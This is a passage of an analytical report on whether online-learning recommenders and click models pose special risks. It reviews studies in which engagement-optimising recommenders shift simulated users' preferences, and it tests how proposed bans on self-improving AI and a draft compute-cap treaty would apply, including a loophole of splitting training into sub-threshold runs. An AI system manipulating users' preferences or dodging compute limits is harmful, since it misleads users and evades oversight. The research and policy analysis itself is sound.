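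Krueger and colleagues point out that the incentive to shift the data often remains in online learning. They describe offline training as a common but "potentially brittle" way to hide that incentive. This is the strongest argument for treating online learning as a hazard of its own, because an online learner's choices affect the examples it will see next, whereas a program that trains on a stored log can't change the log.

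However, ordinary gradient descent passed their tests even though it learned continually, and the clearest failures came from selecting learners on their later results. Companies can select frozen models the same way. A firm might test two frozen models on live users for a month and keep the one whose users return more often. If one model had made its users easier to please, the firm would probably choose it, even though no weights changed during the test.

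### Preference shifts in a simulated population

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, tests something much closer to Russell's argument. It simulates users whose tastes are represented as directions on a circle, all starting near 130°. Users with tastes near 80°, and especially near 270°, choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Users also gradually adopt tastes they expect the feed to satisfy.

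The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another, with reinforcement learning, to maximise engagement over time. They scored the recommendations against the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The last two scores are meant to show whether a recommender satisfied its users or changed their tastes.

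| Recommender in the simulation | By current tastes | By original tastes | By tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning got 31% more engagement than the myopic method, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. It had moved most users' tastes to one part of the circle. The myopic recommender moved them in the same direction, but less far. Adding the two alternative scores to the objective kept tastes much closer to where they started, but reduced engagement by about 30%.

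The researchers also used the simulation to test training without live interaction, because a company may not want to train by reinforcement learning on real people. They fitted a model of user behaviour to stored records and trained a recommender on that model. When tested on the simulated users, the recommender scored 6.40 by their current tastes and −1.24 by their original ones, so it changed them about as much as the version trained on them directly. Banning online updates would not have prevented this, because all of the training took place before the recommender interacted with its users.

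Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning's incentive to manipulate users would lead it to do so, and that nobody had yet measured how much such manipulation happens in practice. Their result shows that Russell's mechanism can work if users behave as he supposes, but not that users do behave that way.

### Loops without any incentive

A recommender can also narrow its users' choices without gaining anything from it. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated 100 users with fixed tastes, adding ten new items each round. In one version, they trained each recommender once, after 50 rounds, and tracked what users chose for another 50. In the other, they began training after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90.

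The researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how much their choices overlapped. If two people have each watched ten videos and share five, they have watched 15 different videos between them, so the overlap is five out of 15, or 33%. The researchers compared this with the overlap under ideal recommendations, since people with similar tastes should share some choices. When the recommender was trained only once, users' choices became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, every method except random recommendation made choices too similar, and the excess kept growing. Users who lost the most from poor recommendations generally also had the most excess overlap.

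Part of the difference may come from the frozen model becoming irrelevant, which would make the result weaker evidence for freezing a model. The frozen model could recommend only items that existed when it was trained, and each user could choose an item only once, so users probably relied on its recommendations less as new items came in. A real platform that froze its model would face the same problem, and its users might not think the extra variety was worth it.

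Chaney and colleagues compared training a model once with training it 90 times, but they did not compare slow retraining with fast. Their result supports the idea that the feedback loop is a cause of the narrowing, and batch retraining has that loop too. In a preliminary test, they reduced the narrowing without retraining less often, by giving some records more weight than others to correct for the influence of past recommendations.

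*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) also lets users' tastes change. In its simulation, a user's interest in an item moves a little in one direction after a click and in the other when the user ignores it. The researchers ran five recommenders for 5,000 rounds, each showing five items at a time from a pool of 100. Interests drifted towards extremes under all five, though most slowly under the one that picked items at random.

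The user's interests drifted fastest under a recommender that learned nothing. It knew exactly which items would change those interests most quickly, and it showed the same five forever. Two bandit methods that continually learned and explored, one of them a relative of LinUCB, caused slower drift. No real system has such perfect knowledge, so this isn't a fair comparison of frozen and live models. But it does show that a feedback loop can occur when only the user changes. If repeated exposure makes people more extreme, a frozen model can cause this by continuing to show them the same kind of item.

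The best remedies in the simulation were continual random exploration and a steady supply of new items. Online learning makes both easier to manage.

### How much does the schedule matter?

Jiang and colleagues also give a simple formula for runaway interest. If $\mu_t$ is a user's interest in an item after $t$ showings and $\bar\mu$ is a resting level, then

$$\mu_t - \bar\mu = (1+k)^t\,(\mu_0 - \bar\mu).$$

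When $k$ is 0.1, each showing multiplies the distance between interest and its resting level by 1.1. Interest returns to that level when $k$ is slightly below zero.

The same arithmetic can describe retraining. A feed might show two percentage points too much political content, and each retraining might multiply that excess by 1.1 because people click on what they see. After ten rounds, the excess would be $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6, times as large, reaching 5.2 points. This would take ten months with monthly retraining and ten days with daily retraining. If users respond that fast, the frequency of retraining matters a great deal because it determines how long people have to notice the growing excess.

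With an update every minute, though, the excess would grow 2.6-fold in ten minutes, and people's tastes don't plausibly change that fast. Once updates are frequent enough, the speed at which users respond limits the growth. Suppose that after each retraining their behaviour moves gradually towards the new level, covering 3.3% of the remaining distance in a day and 63% in a month. With daily retraining, the excess would grow by only 3% in ten days. After ten months it would be 2.7 times its original size, compared with 1.8 times under monthly retraining. Thirty times as many updates would therefore make the drift only about 1.6 times as fast, and updating every minute would speed it up very little more.

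Political views and habits probably change slowly enough that this second calculation is the better guide. Popularity can change within an hour, so live updating could matter more for it. But a frozen model can also make a post go viral if its inputs include the number of likes the post got in the past hour.

Frequent updates can also correct a skew sooner. If users get bored with the extra politics and each retraining cuts the excess by 10%, about 35% of it remains after ten rounds. That takes ten days with daily retraining and ten months with monthly retraining.

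### What happened when people's feeds changed

Field experiments have mostly compared one way of ordering posts with another. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the platforms' normal feeds to ones that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The change had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes, according to the summary in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026).

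Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off might not undo its earlier effects, so they tested switching it both on and off on X, without the company's involvement. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned US users to the platform's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

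The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. An effect of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.083 | 0.000 |
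| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.007 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | −0.004 | 0.002 |

The first four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Switching it on made people 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

Gauthier and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, and people who left it kept following the accounts they already followed. If so, the lasting part of the effect is in each user's list of followed accounts, not in X's weights, and freezing the weights wouldn't change those lists. The researchers acknowledge that people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed in ways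 the researchers couldn't measure.

This is good evidence that a feed can change political views, but it doesn't isolate the effect of live updating. X's algorithmic feed differs from a chronological one in its objective, its feedback loop and its use of a learned model. The experiment changed all of these at once, and X could have altered its algorithm during the study without telling anyone.

Two other experiments changed the order or choice of items more directly. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and the researchers' software moved them up or down the feed. The reranking affected how people felt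 about the other party, but the experiment did not change how often X updated its weights.

In the other, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, researchers rebuilt part of YouTube's recommendation network by hand. One version mostly offered videos from the same political side as the last one watched, and the other offered an equal mix. Participants could watch up to five videos. The one-sided version did little to polarise them. The researchers had fixed both rules in advance, so the study tested something like a frozen recommender. But a single viewing session is too short to reveal a feedback loop that takes months.

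None of these four experiments compared live updating with frozen weights. They suggest that what a feed promotes can matter, at least on X, but they don't show whether the same feed would have done less harm if its model had been updated only once a month.

### When people adapt to the ranking

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the weights changing. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, he argues that a platform's effects emerge from its users' behaviour together with its design, including its algorithms, interface and moderation policies. He compares this to traffic, where adding a road can slow everyone down. As one example, he says US politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention.

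In that example, the politicians did the learning. They could have learned the same lesson from a frozen ranking model that still rewarded attention, perhaps more easily, because the reward would never have changed. Spammers benefit from a frozen filter in the same way. The politicians' learning is also part of a feedback loop, but that loop runs through the people who write posts, so neither freezing the model nor retraining it monthly would break it.

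Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that a Stanford-led study found that X's "For You" feed wrongly treats outrage as interest. If a platform counts an angry reply as a sign that someone wants more of the same, a model will learn to provide more of it, however often the model is updated. Gauthier and colleagues' data are consistent with this emphasis on engagement, since posts in X's algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

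The objective therefore explains outrage better than live updating does. It is a weaker explanation for the narrowing that Chaney and colleagues found, because their recommenders had the same objective in both versions and the excess narrowing grew only with repeated training. Changing the objective also wouldn't fully solve the problem if tastes respond to exposure, since the tastes of Jiang and colleagues' users drifted even when the program chose at random.

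### An experiment that could separate the causes

To find out how much each cause contributes, a platform would have to vary them independently. It could randomly assign users to groups that differ in three ways:

- The objective could be watch time, or users' answers when asked whether a video was worth watching.
- The training data could be everything the group watched, or only videos that the program had picked at random, which would break most of the loop.
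- The weights could change every minute, every month or never.

The frozen groups need no new training data, so this makes ten combinations. If outrage were just as common in the frozen watch-time group as in the live ones, the objective would be the cause. If people's viewing narrowed only where the model trained on its own recommendations, the cause would be the feedback loop. The best evidence that live updating itself causes harm would be a harm that appeared with updates every minute but not with monthly ones.

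Each group would need its own copy of the model, trained only on that group's data, or one group's behaviour would influence another's feed. Every copy would also need a way to score new videos from their descriptions. Otherwise the groups with frozen models would get stale recommendations and might leave, which could look like a reduction in harm. Because random picks produce much less data, the platform would also have to train the comparison groups' models on equally small samples.

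The main results should come from surveys rather than clicks, because clicks are part of what each system is optimized for. Every group should also occasionally see an identical test feed. If the groups then chose differently, it would mean that their tastes had changed, not just what the platform offered them.

The experiment would have to last most of a year to include ten monthly retrainings. Half the overall shift in political attitudes that Gauthier and colleagues found is 0.06 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between any two groups, the experiment would need about 4,400 people in each group, or 44,000 altogether. That is a small number for a large platform, but outside researchers can't set a platform's update schedule. Even this design would miss changes in the behavior of the politicians Narayanan describes, because they respond to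 the platform as a whole. Testing for those changes would mean assigning entire countries or language communities to different systems.

Companies have already run the simplest part of this comparison. ByteDance compared online and batch training in a live test, but its engineers reported only how accurately the model ranked advertisements, not how the ads affected the people who saw them.

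## What would the proposed bans cover if read literally?

Some proposals to stop AI from improving itself ban the behaviour in systems of any size, while others cap the computation that developers may use for training, whatever the system does. Read literally, a ban on the behaviour can cover a home user's spam filter. A cap on computation does not cover small learners, but it may cover the largest recommenders.

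A literal reading doesn't predict how the bans would be applied, because courts and agencies also consider a law's purpose and none of these texts is law yet. But if the wording doesn't distinguish an ad-click model from the systems that worry the drafters, an official will have to make that distinction later, and companies will have to guess what is covered until then.

### Where does the system end?

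The shortest proposed ban is in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The statement proposes that AI must never be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". It has no legal force, but it asks governments to enforce this red line and four others, on power seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception.

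A click model's predictions usually get better as its weights follow recent clicks, so the model improves. Whether it improves "itself" depends on what counts as the AI system. If the system is only the weights, it doesn't improve itself, because the optimiser changes them. But then hardly anything could cross the red line. Even a language model that wrote its own training code and started the training wouldn't cross it, since an optimiser would still change the weights. If the system is everything the company runs, including the optimiser, the logs and the program that sends out new weights, then it clearly improves itself. The same goes for a recommender like Monolith and for a spam filter that trains on its users' reports.

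The word "copy" would cover even more systems. Google copies its click model to many data centres, and Monolith's training servers automatically send new weights to the serving servers. Freezing a model wouldn't take it outside the ban, because cloud software often starts another copy of a frozen model when traffic rises, without anyone approving each copy.

The campaign group ControlAI tried to draw the boundary more carefully in A Narrow Path, its 2024 plan for preventing superintelligence for at least 20 years. One of the plan's four safety conditions, "No AIs improving AIs", forbids AI from playing a major role in research or development that improves AI. It allows AI to correct a programmer's typos but doesn't allow a language model to optimise its own weights.

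When a critic called the condition too costly, the plan's defenders answered that it applied only to "found systems", meaning systems produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. They thought this limit would exempt most harmless software. The reply was that nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, runs on weights found by gradient descent.

That reply is correct about the definition, which also covers Google's click model and ByteDance's recommender. But if the rule concerns found systems that improve AI, the definition protects online learners more than the exchange suggests, because whatever does the improving must itself be a found system. Google's optimiser is a program that McMahan and his colleagues wrote, so no found system improves the click model. Graham's spam filter is even more clearly outside the rule, because it only counts words and puts the counts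 into a formula.

A literal reading would still cover some recommenders. In Kuaishou's TAGR, the generator trains on scores from a reward model, so one found system continually improves another. A spam filter that trained on its own predictions would similarly produce its own training data. It is hard to say whether either system plays a major role in development. Critics of the plan objected to this ambiguity, pointing out that even a short function that searches for good training settings could be judged either way.

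### What does human approval mean?

IDAIS allows self-improvement that has "explicit human approval and assistance". Engineers approve an online learner's update rule, features and limits before launch. If that is enough, the ban permits every properly managed online learner. But it would also permit a program to make a laboratory's AI more capable indefinitely, as long as the laboratory approved the program once, in advance. That is presumably what the scientists wanted to prevent.

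If each change needs its own approval, online learning becomes impossible. Monolith releases new weights about once a minute. A reviewer who spent one minute on each release would have to work around the clock, and would learn very little from a list of changed numbers.

The two ambiguities together give four readings of the red line, and an ordinary online learner breaks it under only one of them:

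| | Approving the method is enough | Each change needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| The system is the weights | Allowed | Allowed |
| The system includes the optimiser | Allowed | Forbidden |

Under the forbidding reading, whether a system crosses the red line would depend on human involvement in its updates, not on how often it updates. The nightly job that predicts how long computing tasks will take would break the rule because it retrains and releases its model with no person involved. A model that engineers updated every hour would not break the rule if they signed off on each version.

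"Assistance" is also hard to interpret. Users who report spam help train the filter, and most of them know it. People who click on an ad also supply training data, but few would say they had assisted an AI system, let alone done so explicitly.

### Recursion and objectives

Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would make such a ban US law. According to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026), the ban would apply to any model that improves itself recursively or that, on its own, alters its core objectives, its containment or its shutdown controls. It would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* describes the target slightly differently, as AI that can improve itself "and" modify its objectives without human input.

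That word matters for the click model, whose updates can't change its objective. If a model has to do both things to fall under the ban, the ban doesn't cover the click model or a spam filter whose fixed goal is to match its users' reports. If either is enough, whether the ban covers them depends on what "recursively" means.

In discussions of AI risk, recursive self-improvement usually means that a system gets better at improving AI, so each round makes the next one more powerful. Online learners don't do this, because getting better at predicting clicks doesn't make a model better at designing click models. The millionth update to Google's click model uses the same rule as the first, and the steps get smaller for common features.

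In mathematics, however, a formula is recursive if it computes each value from the one before, as $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t g_t$ does. A court would probably prefer the first meaning, but Khanna's own explanations tend to leave out the recursion. IANS reported that on NBC in September he described the technology as AI that "isn't being trained anymore by human beings". In EdexLive's 4 December report, *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*, he explains it simply as self-improving AI.

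Khanna says the technology he wants to ban doesn't exist yet, so he can't mean click models, which Microsoft was already updating online in 2010. His statement is good evidence of what he intends, but it would count for less if Congress passed a law whose words plainly covered click models.

It is harder to tell whether a ban would cover TAGR than a click model, because TAGR's reward model keeps changing. The generator's "core objective" stays the same if it means the formula that people wrote. But if it means earning high scores, what the generator is trained to produce can change from day to day without anyone deciding that it should.

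Khanna had apparently not introduced the bill by early December 2026, so this analysis relies on summaries of it, and the final text may well be narrower. Stan reports that the new agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which suggests that advertising systems are not the target. But employees who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties, so engineers at advertising companies would want the bill to exclude their systems explicitly.

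### AI that develops new AI

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is further along. Khanna, who supports it, told NBC that it would specifically target recursive self-improvement, but the sponsors' one-page summary doesn't mention self-improvement. The sponsors come closest to mentioning it in their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, where Casar says the bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans".

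On its own, that phrase could describe an automatic retraining job that produces a new version of a model every night. But a scheduled script runs that job, and few people would call the script AI.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced in the summer of 2026, makes this distinction much more clearly and would not ban anything. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would track how far AI systems can research and develop later models on their own. The center could ask companies in its testing programme for their internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much of the work no human reviewed. Federal tests of new frontier models would also have to measure directly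 how well the models can do this research and development on their own.

A click model that changes every minute under a fixed optimiser does no research, so it falls outside the bill. If the same company had an AI coding agent redesign the model once a year and kept its weights frozen in between, the agent would be doing the kind of research the bill is about. How often a model updates is therefore a very poor guide to whether AI is developing AI.

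Whitesides describes the danger more loosely, warning of what happens when people "let machines train machines". That phrase also describes any server running an optimiser.

### The Sanders-Casar thresholds

The Sanders-Casar bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, contains a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

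No click model or spam filter comes close to qualifying. A click model performs one narrow task and can't be easily modified to do anything else, even if it beats people at predicting clicks on ads in different domains, such as insurance, shoes and holidays.

The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. Under the bill's pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. A model above the threshold that learns from live data would in effect have to stop learning until then.

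Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. Both went to committee. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the proposal as unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress.

In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when the old Congress ends in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. President Trump, who has resisted broad federal oversight of AI, could then veto any that passed, and the Democrats don't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

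### What MIRI's treaty counts as training

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI development, though it acknowledges that the political will doesn't exist yet. A version of the treaty is also on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

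Article II of *If Anyone Builds It* defines AI and training runs very broadly. AI includes systems that "can learn from experience and improve performance". A training run is "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" (its weights), whether by gradients or by another learning method. Every update to a click model, a recommender or a spam filter is therefore a training run or part of one, whatever the system's purpose.

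The limits in Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It* protect small systems. These limits are measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication.

- Below $10^{22}$ FLOP, anyone may train a model without oversight.
- From $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$, a government must report the run to an international agency before it starts.
- Above $10^{24}$, training is forbidden.
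- Post-training, meaning further training of a model after its initial training, has a lower cap of $10^{23}$.

Any training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect also counts as post-training. Today's recommenders would therefore face the lower cap from the first day.

### The arithmetic

If a model uses $c$ operations for each training example and learns from $n$ examples a day, it reaches a limit of $L$ operations after

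$$\text{days} = \frac{L}{c\,n}.$$

An app with 400 million daily users, about as many as Kuaishou's two main feeds have, would produce $10^{11}$ training examples a day if each user saw 250 videos.

As a rule of thumb, training a neural network takes about six operations per example for each weight that the example involves, two for the prediction and four for the gradients. A model that uses 50 million weights for each example needs $3\times10^{8}$ operations per example. Embedding tables add little to this, even if they fill terabytes, because each example looks up only a few rows. A network that uses 5 billion weights needs $3\times10^{10}$ operations, as does one that applies 50 million weights to each of the user's last 100 actions. Recommenders that work like language models therefore take far more computation to train.

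By comparison, a click model based on logistic regression needs only about 1,000 operations per example, if a hundred features are present and each takes about ten operations.

| Model, at $10^{11}$ examples a day | Operations a day | Reaches $10^{22}$ | Reaches $10^{23}$ | Reaches $10^{24}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click model | $10^{14}$ | 270,000 years | 2.7 million years | 27 million years |
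| Smaller recommender | $3\times10^{19}$ | 333 days | 9 years | 91 years |
| Larger recommender | $3\times10^{21}$ | 3.3 days | 33 days | 333 days |

The treaty would never affect the click model or a spam filter that counts words. The smaller recommender uses about $1.1\times10^{22}$ operations a year, so it would reach the reporting threshold late in its first year. The larger one would pass the post-training cap in its fifth week.

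These figures are illustrations, not measurements of any company's system, and they are sensitive to the assumptions. If the larger recommender trained on only a tenth of its examples, as Google's click model does with queries that got no click, it would take 11 months to reach $10^{23}$ operations. The treaty also counts operations in either a 16-bit format or the format actually used, whichever gives the higher total. If one 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit ones, a recommender that trains in 32 bits would reach every limit in half the time.

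The number of chips needed gives a rough check on the larger assumption. The treaty rates Nvidia's H100 chip at $9.9\times10^{14}$ operations a second. The larger recommender would need only 35 of these chips running at full speed, or about 120 at a more realistic 30%. A company that kept 1,000 of them training at 30% would use $2.6\times10^{22}$ operations a day, passing $10^{23}$ within four days and reaching the $10^{25}$ in the Sanders-Casar bill after 13 months. A large advertising business could easily afford a thousand chips, so the larger assumption doesn't look too high.

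Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about $4\times10^{24}$ operations. The larger recommender would use that many in less than four years. By then it would be very good at choosing videos but still unable to write code. A cap on computation works as a safety measure only because more computation tends to bring more general ability in general-purpose models.

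### One run or many?

All these dates assume that every update since the start belongs to a single training run. If each update counts as a separate run, the larger recommender stays far below every limit. One minute of its training takes $2.1\times10^{18}$ operations, nearly 5,000 times less than the reporting threshold.

The treaty's definitions and limits include no rule for when a training run ends. Scher and colleagues describe the treaty as restricting "total training FLOP", which suggests a cumulative total for each model, but the articles set the limits for each run.

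Counting every update separately has odd results. Suppose the company behind the larger recommender can choose how often to retrain, and each retraining starts from the last weights and uses only the data collected since the last retraining.

| Time between updates | Operations per update | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| A minute | $2.1\times10^{18}$ | No oversight |
| A day | $3\times10^{21}$ | No oversight |
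| A week | $2.1\times10^{22}$ | Report before starting |
| 30 days | $9\times10^{22}$ | Report before starting |
| 90 days | $2.7\times10^{23}$ | Forbidden |

The same model learns from the same data in every row. The treaty does the reverse of what a ban on self-modifying AI would aim for. It does not cover a company that updates the model's weights every minute, but a company that retrains four times a year and has months to test each version violates it.

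It would also open a large loophole. A laboratory that wanted to use $10^{25}$ operations to train a new language model could divide the work into slightly more than a thousand pieces, each below $10^{22}$, and call each piece a separate run. MIRI could hardly accept that, so its treaty needs some kind of running total. But with a running total, any model that keeps learning will reach the cap if it stays in service long enough, however harmless it is.

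Companies could reset the total by starting again from random weights. Initial training has the higher cap of $10^{24}$, so a fresh start would give the larger recommender up to 333 days. The new run might not need to count as initial training. The treaty defines pre-training as what happens before a model adapts to any particular task, and a recommender that learns from clicks starting with its first example arguably has no such phase. In that case, none of its later training would be post-training either, and only the general cap would apply. This option isn't available for models that already exist when the treaty takes effect.

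Drafters can write a rule for adding up a model's updates. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft on transparency and audits, counts the original training and all later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications towards a threshold of $10^{26}$. It also limits the category to models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, which leaves out click models of any size. The draft later grew into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The act regulates developers and doesn't ban self-improvement.

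### What would happen on day 34?

If training is counted as a running total, the larger recommender would pass the post-training cap on its 34th day. The country where it operates would then have to report and halt the run, which could resume only with the international agency's approval. The company could keep using the model, because the limits apply to training, but the model would be frozen and would lose accuracy as its users' interests changed.

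If a company ignored the order, its work would count as unauthorised AI development above the limits, which under Article II "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This presumption makes sense for a secret language-model project, but it would be absurd to apply it to a video feed that had simply kept learning.

Online learners would have trouble complying well before they reached the cap, because any run above $10^{22}$ operations must be reported in advance. The report has to include all the training code and an estimate of the total computation, and the agency's staff must have supervised access to all the data. An online learner has no planned end, so it has no natural total. Most of its data don't exist when training begins, because they record what users do in the following months. If the agency hasn't replied after 30 days, the run counts as approved,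 but the agency can extend that period repeatedly.

Compliance would be even harder for a system that retrains from scratch every night on the last 30 days of data. At the larger recommender's scale, each night's run would take $9\times10^{22}$ operations and need its own report. The runs would total $3.3\times10^{25}$ operations over a year, thirty times what the online version uses, but none would exceed the cap.

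Online learning would also complicate inspections. Scher and colleagues say the first step in monitoring is to determine whether chips are running existing AI or training new AI. An online recommender does both continuously. Monolith trains and serves on separate servers, so an inspector could probably tell the two activities apart, but the training servers would never be idle.

The treaty's Executive Council can exempt activities by a two-thirds vote. The text lists safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, along with other activities that the agency's head considers safe. Recommenders are not listed but could qualify. In the version Scher and colleagues describe, the council's first members would be the United States and China, so an exemption for Facebook's or TikTok's feed would need the consent of both.

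Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to "current, safe AI applications", which is a reason to exempt online learning systems. But they may have in mind people using a finished model, whereas continued training is part of how a news recommender works.

### Other systems that learn in use

Many less prominent products also adjust themselves to live data, or can do so if their makers allow it:

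- A bank's fraud detector learns from payments that customers have just reported as stolen.
- A phone keyboard learns the names and slang that its owner types.
- A delivery app corrects its travel times from the journeys its drivers complete.
- A thermostat learns when a household gets up and how fast the house warms.
- A mail program on a home computer learns from its owner's junk button, as Mozilla's does.

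The IDAIS red line has no size limit, so the reading that covers a click model also covers all of these systems. With the home mail filter, the only person available to approve each change is the user, who may not know that the program has weights.

The oldest example may be echo cancellation, which stops callers from hearing their own voices. Many echo cancellers use the least mean squares algorithm, which dates from 1960 and is online gradient descent applied to squared error. The algorithm updates its weights with every sound sample. With 1,000 weights and 16,000 samples a second, it performs about $5.5\times10^{12}$ operations a day and would take about 5 million years to reach the treaty's reporting threshold. It meets MIRI's definition, which requires only that a system learn from experience and improve its performance, though few people would call it AI.

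No sponsor or critic of these proposals appears to have publicly discussed ad-click models, recommenders or spam filters, even though such systems were already updating their own weights. Khanna, Sanders, Casar and Whitesides talk about frontier laboratories and loss of control. ControlAI's critics warned of harm to AI research and to products like ChatGPT.

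## How do existing laws treat systems that keep learning after release?

Well before the proposed bans, other lawmakers and regulators had to decide how to treat ordinary products whose weights keep changing. China requires medical device manufacturers to freeze their models, while the United States lets them get certain changes approved in advance. Under the EU's AI Act, a system's obligations depend first on its purpose, and spam filters have almost none, however often they update.

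### Locked and adaptive devices

In the United States, manufacturers need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling many medical devices, including software that diagnoses or treats disease. They generally need a new authorisation for any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This works for a product that changes once a year, but if every update to a model counted as such a change, a manufacturer that updated its model every minute would have to file 1,440 applications a day.

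The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defined a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan might get a different reading next month. The AI devices that the FDA had authorised by then were typically locked.

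The definition of a locked device is slightly narrower than that of a frozen model. A frozen recommender that shows a random article on one view in ten would not count as locked, because it gives different results for the same reader.

The FDA also distinguished learning from updating. An algorithm learns when a program computes how the algorithm's behaviour should change, and it is updated when the manufacturer deploys the new version. Monolith similarly separates its training servers from its serving servers. A manufacturer could let a copy of its model learn in the laboratory all year, and nothing would change for patients until it released the result.

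The agency proposed reviewing changes before they happened. In the original application, the manufacturer would define a "region of potential changes" for the device and describe how it would make them. There would be limits on how much a device could change under this process. For example, software that used skin images to manage the healing of scars would not be allowed to start diagnosing melanoma, where a mistake is far more dangerous.

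### Safe without the updates

FDA warned in 2019 that it might need new legal powers to carry this out fully, and Congress granted them in December 2022. Under the provision, now in Title 21 of the U.S. Code, a manufacturer does not need a new application for a change that is consistent with a plan FDA has already approved. The provision covers all medical devices, not only those with AI.

The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't sell a weak tumour detector on the promise that it will improve by learning from patients. Search engines do something close to this with a new ad. They guess its click rate at first, then correct the guess as people click or don't.

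Many devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If the older device has a change plan, the U.S. Code requires the comparison to use the version from before the plan's changes. Otherwise a rival could compare its product with a version whose performance had changed through learning and that FDA had never examined directly. Once FDA has cleared an updated version in a later application, rivals can use that version too.

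### What a plan contains

The details are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), final guidance from December of that year. The guidance isn't binding, and plans are optional, so a manufacturer can still file a new application for each significant change. A plan has these parts:

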